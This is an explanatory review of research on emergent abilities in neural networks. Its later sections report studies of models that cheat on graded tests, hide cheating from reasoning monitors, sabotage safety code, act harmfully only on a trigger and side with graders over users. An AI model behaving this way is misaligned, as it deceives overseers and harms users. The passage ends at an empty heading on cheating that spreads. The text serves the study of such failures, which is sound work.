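Most scaling studies train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small Transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. The likelihood of success rose fairly gradually with model size.

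A graph with one model per size can make such a gradual rise look like a jump. Suppose the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A researcher who trains a single model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes above it. The jump could fall between any two adjacent sizes. Some of the thresholds in Wei and colleagues' survey may have arisen this way, though nobody has trained enough large models to check.

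The ability also had a real threshold in depth. No one-layer model managed the longer sums, however wide it was, and highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. The typical model succeeded only at larger sizes, so a researcher with only one model per size would probably have overestimated the size the ability requires.

In a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues took a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, and trained 80 versions on news articles mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some versions stayed near zero while others reached 25%, the score expected from guessing, or more. Above 20%, all versions did about as well as guessing or better.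 The split at 10% remained when the researchers measured loss on the exam instead of marking answers right or wrong, so the scoring rule does not explain it. However, the loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 versions, so a developer who tracked only that loss could not have told which group a model belonged to.

The third experiment trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit every example of this kind in the training data: move the main verb's auxiliary, or move the first auxiliary in the sentence. They give different results for a sentence such as "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move", where only the first rule produces good English. When 90% of the other training sentences had a structure that favours the correct rule, models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, applying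 neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers consistently followed the correct rule and scored 100%, but some consistently followed the other rule and scored 0%.

### Transplanting an attention pattern

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared training runs with different random seeds and studied the models' internals. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 154 published checkpoints from each training run. They examined five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each.

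The first task was to repeat a string. Given the string "1 … 9" and then the same string without its last token, the model should predict "9". The ability counted as present once "9" became the most likely next token. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did, at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a single run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. For most of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

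The researchers then compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it. They gave both the same prompt and, one head at a time, replaced the earlier checkpoint's attention weights with those from the same head in the later one. They changed nothing else, including the values that the head averages. They then picked the 16 heads whose new weights most raised the probability of the right token, leaving out heads whose main change was to attend more to the first token of the text. With all 16 patterns in place, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the difference. In two familiar patterns, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied.

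Baherwani and colleagues found much the same on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared before, continuing a numbered list, and identifying who receives something in a sentence about John and Mary. In the last task, one head attended to "John" before the ability appeared and mostly to "Mary" afterwards.

The transplant makes the task easier because the inserted attention weights come from the same prompt the model has to answer. In a copying task, a pattern that points to the right token contains much of the solution. But the earlier checkpoint could still turn that pattern into the right answer, so it already had most of what the task requires and lacked the attention patterns. This looks like the case Krakauer and colleagues described, in which a program is missing its last piece.

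The ability is also less unified than a name like "copying" suggests. Different prompts for the same task began to work at different times in training. In the models with 410 million parameters, the important heads for two such prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads picked at random. In one model the overlap was 7%.

To see what makes a pattern hard to learn, the researchers trained small Transformers on a puzzle with 16 input bits and 16 output bits. Each output bit shows whether the sum of three input bits is odd or even, and the network must find which three. There are 560 possible sets of three for each output. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network found one of the sets. The order in which it found them depended on the random seed. With 32 bits, the network almost always failed to learn the puzzle within 10,000 steps, except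 when each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. This may be partly because there are so many possible sets, with about 600 million ways to choose 16 bits out of 32. When the researchers nudged the attention weights towards the correct bits, the flat periods disappeared and the network learned the 16-bit puzzle almost at once.

### Grokking

A network can also fit its training examples perfectly long before it learns the general rule. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI named this grokking in 2022. They trained small networks on arithmetic tables in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock, and left out some entries. One network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million steps to do as well on the missing entries.

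Neel Nanda and colleagues later worked out how such a network adds. It represents each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 would be 270 degrees and 5 would be 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network combines the sines and cosines of the two angles using standard trigonometric formulas, which nobody had programmed into it. It then gives the highest score to the answer whose angle matches the sum.

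Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they measured how much of it was in place at each training step. It had grown steadily while the test score was still poor, and the score jumped when the network lost the parameters it had used for memorising. Similarly, in a random graph, the average group size is an early sign of the giant group. But the researchers could construct their measure only after analysing a network whose score had already jumped.

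Grokking is a poor model for most of pretraining. A language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times, so it has less chance to memorise everything first. Baherwani and colleagues also point out that training loss drops suddenly in their experiments, whereas in grokking it is already low when performance on unseen data improves.

### Predicting the moment

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) uses random graphs to predict when a network will acquire an ability. The researchers trained a small Transformer on an artificial language with 900 things, 18,000 properties and ten classes, such as humans. The training sentences stated only some of the valid combinations of things and properties. For example, after reading that the man was tall, the man was stoic and the lawyer was stoic, the network could infer that a lawyer can also be tall.

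Their theory treats things and properties as nodes, and adds a link whenever a sentence combines two of them. Let a class have E things and K properties, and let p be the fraction of possible pairs that the network has seen. A thing is linked to about pK properties, and each property to about pE things. Going from a thing to its properties and on to other things therefore multiplies the number of nodes reached by about pK × pE. If this product is less than 1, the chain dies out, and if it is more than 1, the chain keeps growing until it connects much of the class. The threshold is

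p = 1 / √(E × K)

which corresponds to √(E × K) pairs. A class in the main experiment had 90 things and 1,800 properties, so about 400 of its 162,000 possible pairs would be enough to form a large connected group.

New pairs arrive at a steady rate, so the theory predicts that the training time until the network generalises should grow with the square root of K, the number of properties. Quadrupling the number of properties should therefore double the time, though the theory does not give the number of training steps. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, the point at which the network began to choose valid properties for unseen pairs moved as predicted. Memorised pairs could account for a score of at most 20%, and the network reached 30 to 35%.

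The prediction failed for unscrambling sentences, a second ability that depends on the same knowledge. The wait before this ability appeared grew with the number of properties, K, as K to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties made the wait eight times as long. With twice as many things in the language, the exponent rose to nearly 2. The researchers had no explanation. A forecast of this more practical skill based on the theory would have been much too early.

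Another theory makes predictions from how often each skill occurs in the data. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, studied networks learning several odd-or-even puzzles at once. In their model, how well the network has learned skill k by time T, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

1 / (1 + c × exp(−r × fₖ × T))

where fₖ is the skill's frequency in the data, c depends on the starting point and r is a learning rate. Frequency and time appear only as a product, so a skill that is half as common takes twice as long. The researchers fitted the model to a network learning one skill and then predicted when another would learn each of five. In their data, the second skill should take about 3 times as long as the first and the fifth about 13 times as long, and the network roughly followed this pattern.

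Such forecasts require a list of separate skills and their frequencies, which nobody has for ordinary text. Nam and colleagues add that their model does not cover complex interactions between skills. More general theories tend to be less specific about when abilities appear. Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, define emergence by what happens as data, parameters and training steps grow without limit. They conclude that designs like GPT-2 can show emergence and designs like GPT-1 cannot, but this does not predict when any particular ability will appear.

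### A board inside the network

A network that can do a task may have formed a compact description of its subject or collected many separate tricks. Researchers have studied this question most closely with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each new disc turns over any line of opposing discs that it traps. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes Othello-GPT, a small Transformer that learned to predict a legal next move from only lists of moves, such as "A4", without being given the rules or any other knowledge of the game.

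In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the network, the researchers trained a separate program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the network's internal numbers. The probe worked well, but a probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal numbers and found that the predicted moves changed accordingly. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) reports that after such an edit the network almost always predicts only moves that are legal on the edited board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports signs of the board in seven language models trained on the game, with up to 99% accuracy.

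A later study, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024), suggests that the network works out the board using many independent rules that each cover a small part of it. One rule might update B4 and C4 when someone plays A4, and another might cover the same situation one row down. A person would use one rule for the whole board, and the study could not exclude the possibility that the network also has such a rule. One reader replied in the comments that a large set of local rules may be close to the best that a network of this design can do, since applying a single rule everywhere is not necessarily more efficient for it.

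Both findings can be right, because the board is a compact description even if the network computes it with thousands of local rules. Under the five conditions of Krakauer and colleagues, there is a good case that Othello-GPT shows compression and a weaker case that it has a small set of basic elements. An engineer who can read the internal board can predict the network's moves without following every parameter. But if the network does rely on thousands of local rules, the engineer cannot infer from one correct position that it will handle a rare one.

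Other networks may be less of a patchwork. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess program Leela Chess Zero internally represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

### From small models to large ones

The largest Pythia model in the attention study has less than 1/400 as many parameters as GPT-3. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simple and that more sophisticated abilities in larger models may behave differently.

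Small experiments are most convincing as evidence of what training can produce. Gradient descent on plain text can assemble a working procedure that nobody wrote, and attention heads that match and copy also exist in a language model with 66 billion parameters. It is harder to infer from a small model how much a mechanism matters in a larger one. The 3-billion-parameter model kept some of its ability without induction heads, which suggests that larger models have other ways to produce the same behaviour.

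The role of chance probably changes with model size as well. Every Pythia model above a certain size learned to copy, so whether a frontier model can copy is unlikely to depend on luck. Luck could still matter for abilities that a large model is barely able to learn. The question-forming models are more worrying, because even the larger networks learned different rules from one another. It is unknown whether networks with billions of parameters and far more varied data would also differ, since nobody has trained dozens of them from scratch to compare.

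### What knowing the mechanism allows people to foresee

The GPT-2 and GPT-3 teams foresaw in-context learning before anyone had a detailed account of induction heads, so forecasting induced behaviour does not require an explanation of the mechanism.

The explanation did allow more precise forecasts. It implied that one-layer models would start to learn from context if their keys included the previous token, and they did. But no one could have predicted from it that people would use learning from context to translate letters or sort their mail, because a rule for matching and copying tokens does not specify how people will use it.

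When a behaviour depends on the seed, researchers can train many small models to estimate how often each outcome occurs. A company that trains one large model gets only one outcome, and would have to test the finished model to find out which. A test made from examples like those in training would not be enough. Both groups of question-forming models could turn "My unicorn does move" into a correct question, and the difference between them showed only on sentences with a second auxiliary.

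## Experiments where further training changed untargeted behaviour

Developers usually train a pretrained model further before releasing it, to make it follow instructions, write code or refuse dangerous requests. Researchers can check whether a stage of this training also has unintended effects by questioning the model before and after it about matters the training didn't cover.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

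In February 2025 Jan Betley and others reported that they had taught a model to write unsafe code, and that it then gave malicious answers in ordinary conversation. Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe that experiment and several later ones in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The requests did not mention security, and the answers contained only code, with no comment. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code in the answer copies it and then gives everyone on the computer permission to change it.

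The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks, as intended. Betley and colleagues then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They had GPT-4o rate the harm in each answer from 0 to 100, and discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. It advised a bored user to look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs, and suggested a hitman to someone who was tired of their husband. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

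They compared this model with three others. One was trained on secure code, and another on examples of complying with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class. None of the three became broadly harmful in the same way. The third comparison matters most because it means that the code alone does not produce the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply, which is to help when a teacher asks for flawed code but not when the assistant slips it to an unsuspecting user.

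A second dataset consisted of number sequences rather than code. The researchers told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue almost 15,000 sequences, then removed that instruction from the data. The remaining data was mostly innocuous, though numbers with bad associations, such as 666, came up often. A model fine-tuned on these sequences also gave harmful answers, particularly when a question had the same format as the training examples. Models fine-tuned on sequences written without the instruction gave almost no harmful answers.

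The researchers also looked for a safe point at which to stop training. They trained an open model from Alibaba on either secure or insecure code and tested it every ten steps. From about step 40, harmful answers became steadily more probable in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on secure code. The insecure-code model was still improving at the coding task at that point, so a developer could not have stopped training after it learned the task but before the side effect appeared.

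Betley and colleagues chose "emergent" because language-model researchers use it for unexpected behaviour found only in sufficiently large or capable models. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models, but appeared in about 20% of answers from GPT-4o and about 50% from the newer GPT-4.1. It therefore fits both the 2021 sense of emergence and, roughly, the later sense of a scale-dependent ability. It also surprised specialists, though neither sense requires surprise.

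### A character learned in pretraining

In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed an explanation for why a model would learn something so much broader than its examples. In pretraining, a model is trained on text by and about all sorts of people, and learns to continue it in character. When fine-tuning rewards bad answers, one way to reduce the loss is to strengthen a character who gives bad answers, which also strengthens that character's other habits.

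A simple probability calculation suggests that two flawed answers might be enough evidence for this. Suppose that one answer in a thousand comes from a malicious character who gives flawed code 90% of the time, and the rest come from a helpful assistant who does so 1% of the time. One flawed answer multiplies the odds in favour of the malicious character by 90, from 1:999 to about 1:11. A second raises them to about 8:1. If the user asked for flawed code, though, both characters would supply it, so the odds would hardly change. Gradient descent does not carry out this calculation, but if training works in a similar way, that would explain why the teaching examples did no harm.

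Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. At each layer, the model represents a token as a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list from a middle layer as a combination of a few directions out of about 2.1 million. Many of these directions, or features, correspond to something a person can recognise. They then took four steps:

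1. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and found that it became broadly harmful, as it had with insecure code.
2. They measured how strongly each feature was active on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
3. They added a multiple of each feature's direction to the original model's internal numbers, which researchers call steering, and selected the ten features that most increased harmful answers.
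4. They subtracted the same features in the fine-tuned models, and harmful answers became less common.

The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues named the toxic persona, was most active on pretraining text that quotes morally questionable characters. Several of the other features related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Among the models the team examined, the rise in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated those that had become broadly harmful from those that had not.

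Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for inaccurate answers in a few subjects, and it too became broadly harmful. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". Fine-tuning on thousands of written answers might pass on a lot of hidden information about the character that wrote them, but reinforcement learning gives the model only a number for each attempt. A single number contains too little information to describe a character, so this result is further evidence that the model probably had the character already.

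In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar persona features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced harmful answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) presents a rival explanation, that fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. But Betley and colleagues also got harmful answers after fine-tuning a pretrained model that had no safety training to lose. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as susceptible as the ordinary one. In their reinforcement-learning tests, however, models without safety training became considerably worse than models with it. Safety training therefore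 seems to offer some protection in that setting, but its loss can't be the whole cause.

### Reversal and early warning

Wang and colleagues largely repaired the model that had learned from insecure code by training it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were harmful. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced the figure to 0.5%. Some other kinds of misconduct did not fully return to their original level, and the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

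Knowing the mechanism also gave Wang and colleagues a warning sign. When they trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, harmful answers appeared once 25% of the health examples were wrong, or 75% of the code examples were insecure. But the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the test still found no harmful answers. The feature gave early warning, like the average group size in a random graph, but the researchers acknowledge that they identified it by studying misbehaviour they already knew about.

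### Benefits that spread

If training strengthens general tendencies, good behaviour should spread as well. Developers knew this before researchers described emergent misalignment. In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human ratings to follow instructions. At least 96% of the training data was in English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages and became better at answering questions about code. However, it often replied in English to requests in other languages.

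More recently, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to produce this kind of spread on purpose. They used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations in health, science, education and other fields. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models...*, these situations were a small part of the training mixture, and the model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests. Training on health situations alone also improved its scores on tests of deception and reward hacking, and training without any health or science situations improved its scores on health tests. Later attempts to make the model harmful by fine-tuning had less effect on it than on the ordinary version.

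Jagadeesh and colleagues hoped for broad improvement, so the overall result did not surprise them. But no one could have predicted from the training data how health conversations would affect cheating. Merton's warning against treating every unforeseen effect as bad applies here. A developer who relies on good behaviour spreading also has to accept that bad behaviour can spread by the same route.

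### Cheating that spread, and cheating that stayed put

Reward hacking can put bad examples into training without anyone noticing, because the model produces them itself and the scoring system marks them as successes. People who add insecure code to a dataset, by contrast, know that they are supplying bad examples. Anthropic studied the consequences of reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025).

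The researchers started with a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in additional training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real models and that were open to these tricks. One trick was to make the program exit before the tests ran, with a code that the test software treated as success. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be better behaved than it was, though they had not trained it to do any of these things. When they asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

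Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but the misconduct persisted when it worked on longer tasks with tools. Three measures worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last, called inoculation prompting, reduced the spread to other misconduct by 75 to 90%, although the model still cheated almost every time. As in the comparison where users asked for insecure code, the model does the same thing during training, but the prompt makes it permissible.

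*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions of this kind can hide emergent misalignment without removing it, by making it depend on a cue in the prompt. Betley and colleagues had already trained a model that gave harmful answers only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, so it would have seemed harmless to anyone who tested it without the trigger.

Learned cheating does not always spread so widely. Wang and colleagues found that models which had learned to cheat on real programming problems became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but gave no harmful answers on their main test. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an August 2026 study in which Anthropic's Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, including many that were nearly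 impossible to do honestly. The model cheated on all kinds of graded tasks, but it was no worse than the ordinary model when a user asked for help with a terrorist plot or urged it to escape its developers' control. It complied with such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

In this case the cheating spread to anything that looked like a graded task, which is what the training tasks had in common. This partly explains why the result differed from that of training on insecure code, where the examples shared a harmful intention. It cannot be used to predict how a model will generalise, because any set of examples has many features in common and nobody can yet tell in advance which of them a model will learn.

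### Learning to please the grader

A model that cheats only when somebody is grading it might be responding to the grader itself. This is hard to test because a helpful model and a model that seeks high scores usually behave alike. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) gives an example from programming. If researchers convince a model that its grader prefers one way of writing a loop, and it starts writing loops that way, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have concluded that the user would also like loops written that way.

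Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model would do what it believed the grader wanted or what it believed users or developers wanted. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned them on invented documents that described these wishes as conflicting. Later versions sided more with the grader, although the tasks rewarded correct solutions and nobody had intended to teach the model to favour the grader.

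The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to repeat it with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models differ in so many ways that one failed replication can't show which difference matters.

Grading can also teach a model to hide what it does. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model during training whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model still cheated often but largely stopped mentioning it, so people reading the reasoning were less likely to notice. The researchers advised developers to avoid strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

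Suppose a developer means to penalise only cheating, but mistakenly applies the penalty to the written reasoning too. The model would talk openly about cheating less often, which would look like an improvement, but it might secretly cheat more. Nobody would have intended this, but anyone who knew the 2025 experiment could have foreseen it, so in Merton's terms the cause would be error.

### How selection carries other traits along

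Evolutionary biologists have a formula for how selection for one trait changes another. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, arrived at the same formula, the Price equation, when they worked out how reinforcement learning shifts probability between a model's possible answers. In its simplest form,

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

where z measures how strongly an answer shows the trait and w is the factor by which training raises or lowers that answer's weight. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when the answers that training favours also tend to show the trait.

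Suppose that half of a model's answers to programming questions pass the tests. Flattery appears in 30% of the passing answers and 10% of the failing ones, so 20% of all answers flatter the user. Training then doubles the weight of every passing answer and leaves the others unchanged. Two thirds of the answers will now pass, and the share with flattery will be 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 23%. The formula gives the same result, since the covariance is 0.05 and the average weight is 1.5, so flattery rises by 0.05 / 1.5, or about 3.3 percentage points. Flattery increases even though the tests don't measure it, because it is more common among passing answers. If it had been equally common among passing and failing answers, its share would not have changed.

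Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, after the way a gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one. They checked the formula on language models during reinforcement learning and found that its estimates closely followed the measured traits. A developer could use it to see which way a trait is changing before the change becomes large, but only if they have thought to measure that trait. The simple version above also covers only the training questions. Emergent misalignment appears on unrelated questions, where a change in the same parameters can have effects that the covariance on the training questions would not reveal.

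Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause it, so that people can measure which pressures make bad traits spread. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as trying to work out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* had earlier reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model.

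A small calculation shows why variety could matter so much. Suppose a model starts out 10,000 times less likely to think about the grader than to use a habit that suits one kind of task. Training runs for 200 updates, and each update multiplies by 1.1 the odds of any strategy that scored well. With one kind of task, both strategies grow equally, and the habit stays 10,000 times more likely. With ten kinds of task, each needs its own habit, which gets only 20 updates, while thinking about the grader works on every task and gets all 200. Thinking about the grader then ends up about 2,800 times more likely than any one habit.

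The calculation assumes that a very rare strategy still appears often enough for training to reinforce it, which may not be true. It also applies to any strategy that works everywhere, which includes honestly trying to do what the user wants as well as trying to please the grader. Which of the two training favours depends on how often the grader's verdict differs from what the user wanted, because pleasing the grader scores better only in those cases. On this view, varied training with reliable graders could encourage the broad good behaviour that Jagadeesh and colleagues reported, while equally varied training with tasks that can be cheated could do the opposite. Nobody has yet tested this by changing the variety of the training and the reliability of the graders separately in a large model.

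### Questions, settings and models

A figure such as 20% depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues selected eight, and a model would also average 20% if it gave harmful answers to four of them 40% of the time and never to the other four. When they asked for answers in the form of computer code, harmful answers became more common, even in some models that had seemed unaffected. They also relied on a model to judge the answers. Wang and colleagues addressed some of these problems by using 44 questions and a stricter definition of harm, and by checking samples of the answers by hand, and they still found the effect. The comparison with the original model is also more reliable than the percentage, since both models were given the same questions and only the further-trained one gave harmful answers.

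Harmful talk may not predict harmful action, and Betley and colleagues say that their tests may not show how much damage a model could do in practice. Anthropic's sabotage trials come closer to real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares tests with real use. It reports that models which often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in similar tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that did better on the test generally did better in real use too, so the test was useful for ranking models even though its absolute figures were inaccurate.

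Critics can also object that the researchers arranged for the bad behaviour. Language models wrote the insecure code and the wrong advice at the researchers' request, and Anthropic's researchers told their model how to cheat. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary text written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. The objection is fair if the experiments are used to estimate how often broad misalignment occurs. It is weaker against the claim that it can occur, because the researchers arranged only the narrow behaviour. The cheating study also used tasks from real training, and developers have since reported models that cheated or broke rules outside experiments.

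Results differ between models. After the same training, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 20% of the time and Alibaba's model less than 10% of the time. In another group's tests, the rate increased with model size in two families of models but not in Google's Gemma. Ordinary reward hacking varies just as much. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while several other companies' models had rates above 10%.

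A developer therefore cannot assume that a side effect found in one model will appear in the next, or that its absence in a small model makes a large one safe. Asking a model a few dozen questions unrelated to the training task, before and after each stage of training, takes little effort and would have revealed the effect of the insecure code within minutes. It would have missed the model with the trigger and the early rise in the toxic persona feature, which was detectable only inside the network.

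## Experiments with groups of interacting models

Interacting with other models can also change a model's behaviour, without further training. Companies increasingly run models as agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision, and let them read and build on one another's work. Emergence here has its older sense of a collective result that arises as each part responds to what is near it, as in flocks and ant trails. Developers mostly test one model at a time, so they may miss such results.

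### How a group settles on a word

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a naming game. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a group of 24 copies of the same model, and each agent chooses one of ten letters. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt lists its own choices, its partners' choices and the points from its last five rounds. The prompt describes a game between two players, so the agents have no hint that a larger group exists or that it should agree on anything.

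All four models in the study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, reached agreement anyway. At first most meetings failed and several letters were about equally common. Then one letter became more common than the others, and soon every agent was using it. An agent that has just succeeded with a letter nearly always chooses it again, so a letter that becomes slightly more common produces more matches and spreads further. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly as groups of 24.

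The researchers expected agreement because Andrea Baronchelli had studied the naming game in simple simulations since 2006 and had seen groups of people settle on names in the same way. They were surprised that some letters won far more often than others, although the rules treat all letters alike. Part of the reason was that single agents already preferred A, so groups always chose it when all 26 letters were available. But groups also favoured particular letters when single agents had no preference. In *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, an announcement from his university, City St George's, Baronchelli says the team was surprised that bias could arise between agents.

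A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows where the bias comes from. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, too close to half to count as a preference. By the third round it favoured M. The table gives its choices for the eight most likely memories, each beside its mirror image, in which Q and M trade places:

| The agent's last two rounds | Chance it now chooses M | Chance it chooses Q if the letters are swapped |
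|---|---|---|
| Chose M and met Q, then chose Q and met M | 85% | 45% |
| A mismatch, then a match on M | 100% | 99.6% |
| A match on Q, then chose Q and met M | 94% | 84% |
| Two matches on M | 99.9% | 98.9% |

A model that treated the letters alike would have the same figure in both columns. The chance of choosing M, averaged across the eight memories, is 56.3%, and about five of the 6.3 percentage points above 50% come from agents that have failed twice. A small lead like this grows because agents then meet M more often in successful rounds. A version of the model without fine-tuning also developed a bias, so pretraining is enough to produce one.

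Flint Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn settled conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% can change a convention. Among the models, the smallest share of committed agents that worked ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for Llama 2. The comparison is rough because the Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory. The letter that tended to win was also harder to displace, and groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any committed agents.

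### Predicting the group from one model

Flint Ashery and colleagues write that the collective bias is not easy to deduce from isolated agents. This is true of an agent with an empty memory, but the figures in the table came from showing different memories to a single model, without any group.

The same three researchers and a fourth turned this into a forecasting method in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible memory. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups without running the model again, and the results closely matched those of real groups of models. So tests of a single model did predict the group's behaviour, once they covered every situation an agent could face in the group.

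Few real tests can cover every memory an agent could have. With two words to choose from and a memory of five rounds, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. With ten words, there are ten billion possible memories with all five rounds filled, and deployed agents read free text rather than words from a fixed list.

The simulations covered eleven pairs of words and four models. Groups of 24 agents sometimes exaggerated a preference that single agents already had, sometimes developed one that single agents lacked, and sometimes reversed it. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single agents from all four models had almost identical preferences between "her" and "his", but groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two.

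For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation. Let xₖ be the share of agents with memory k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

rate of change of xₖ = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The first term counts agents that leave memory k, and the sum counts those that arrive at it. The equation is a coarse-graining because it tracks the share of agents with each memory and ignores which agents they are. It works because chance matters less as groups grow. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", 63% of small groups settled on "African", and all of the largest groups did. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a team of a dozen agents may be harder to predict than a much larger group.

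*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents follow the majority opinion in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased, and the models' own leanings had less effect. Larger groups are therefore probably at least as likely as smaller ones to get stuck on an opinion that the model would not favour by itself.

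### Cheating that spreads

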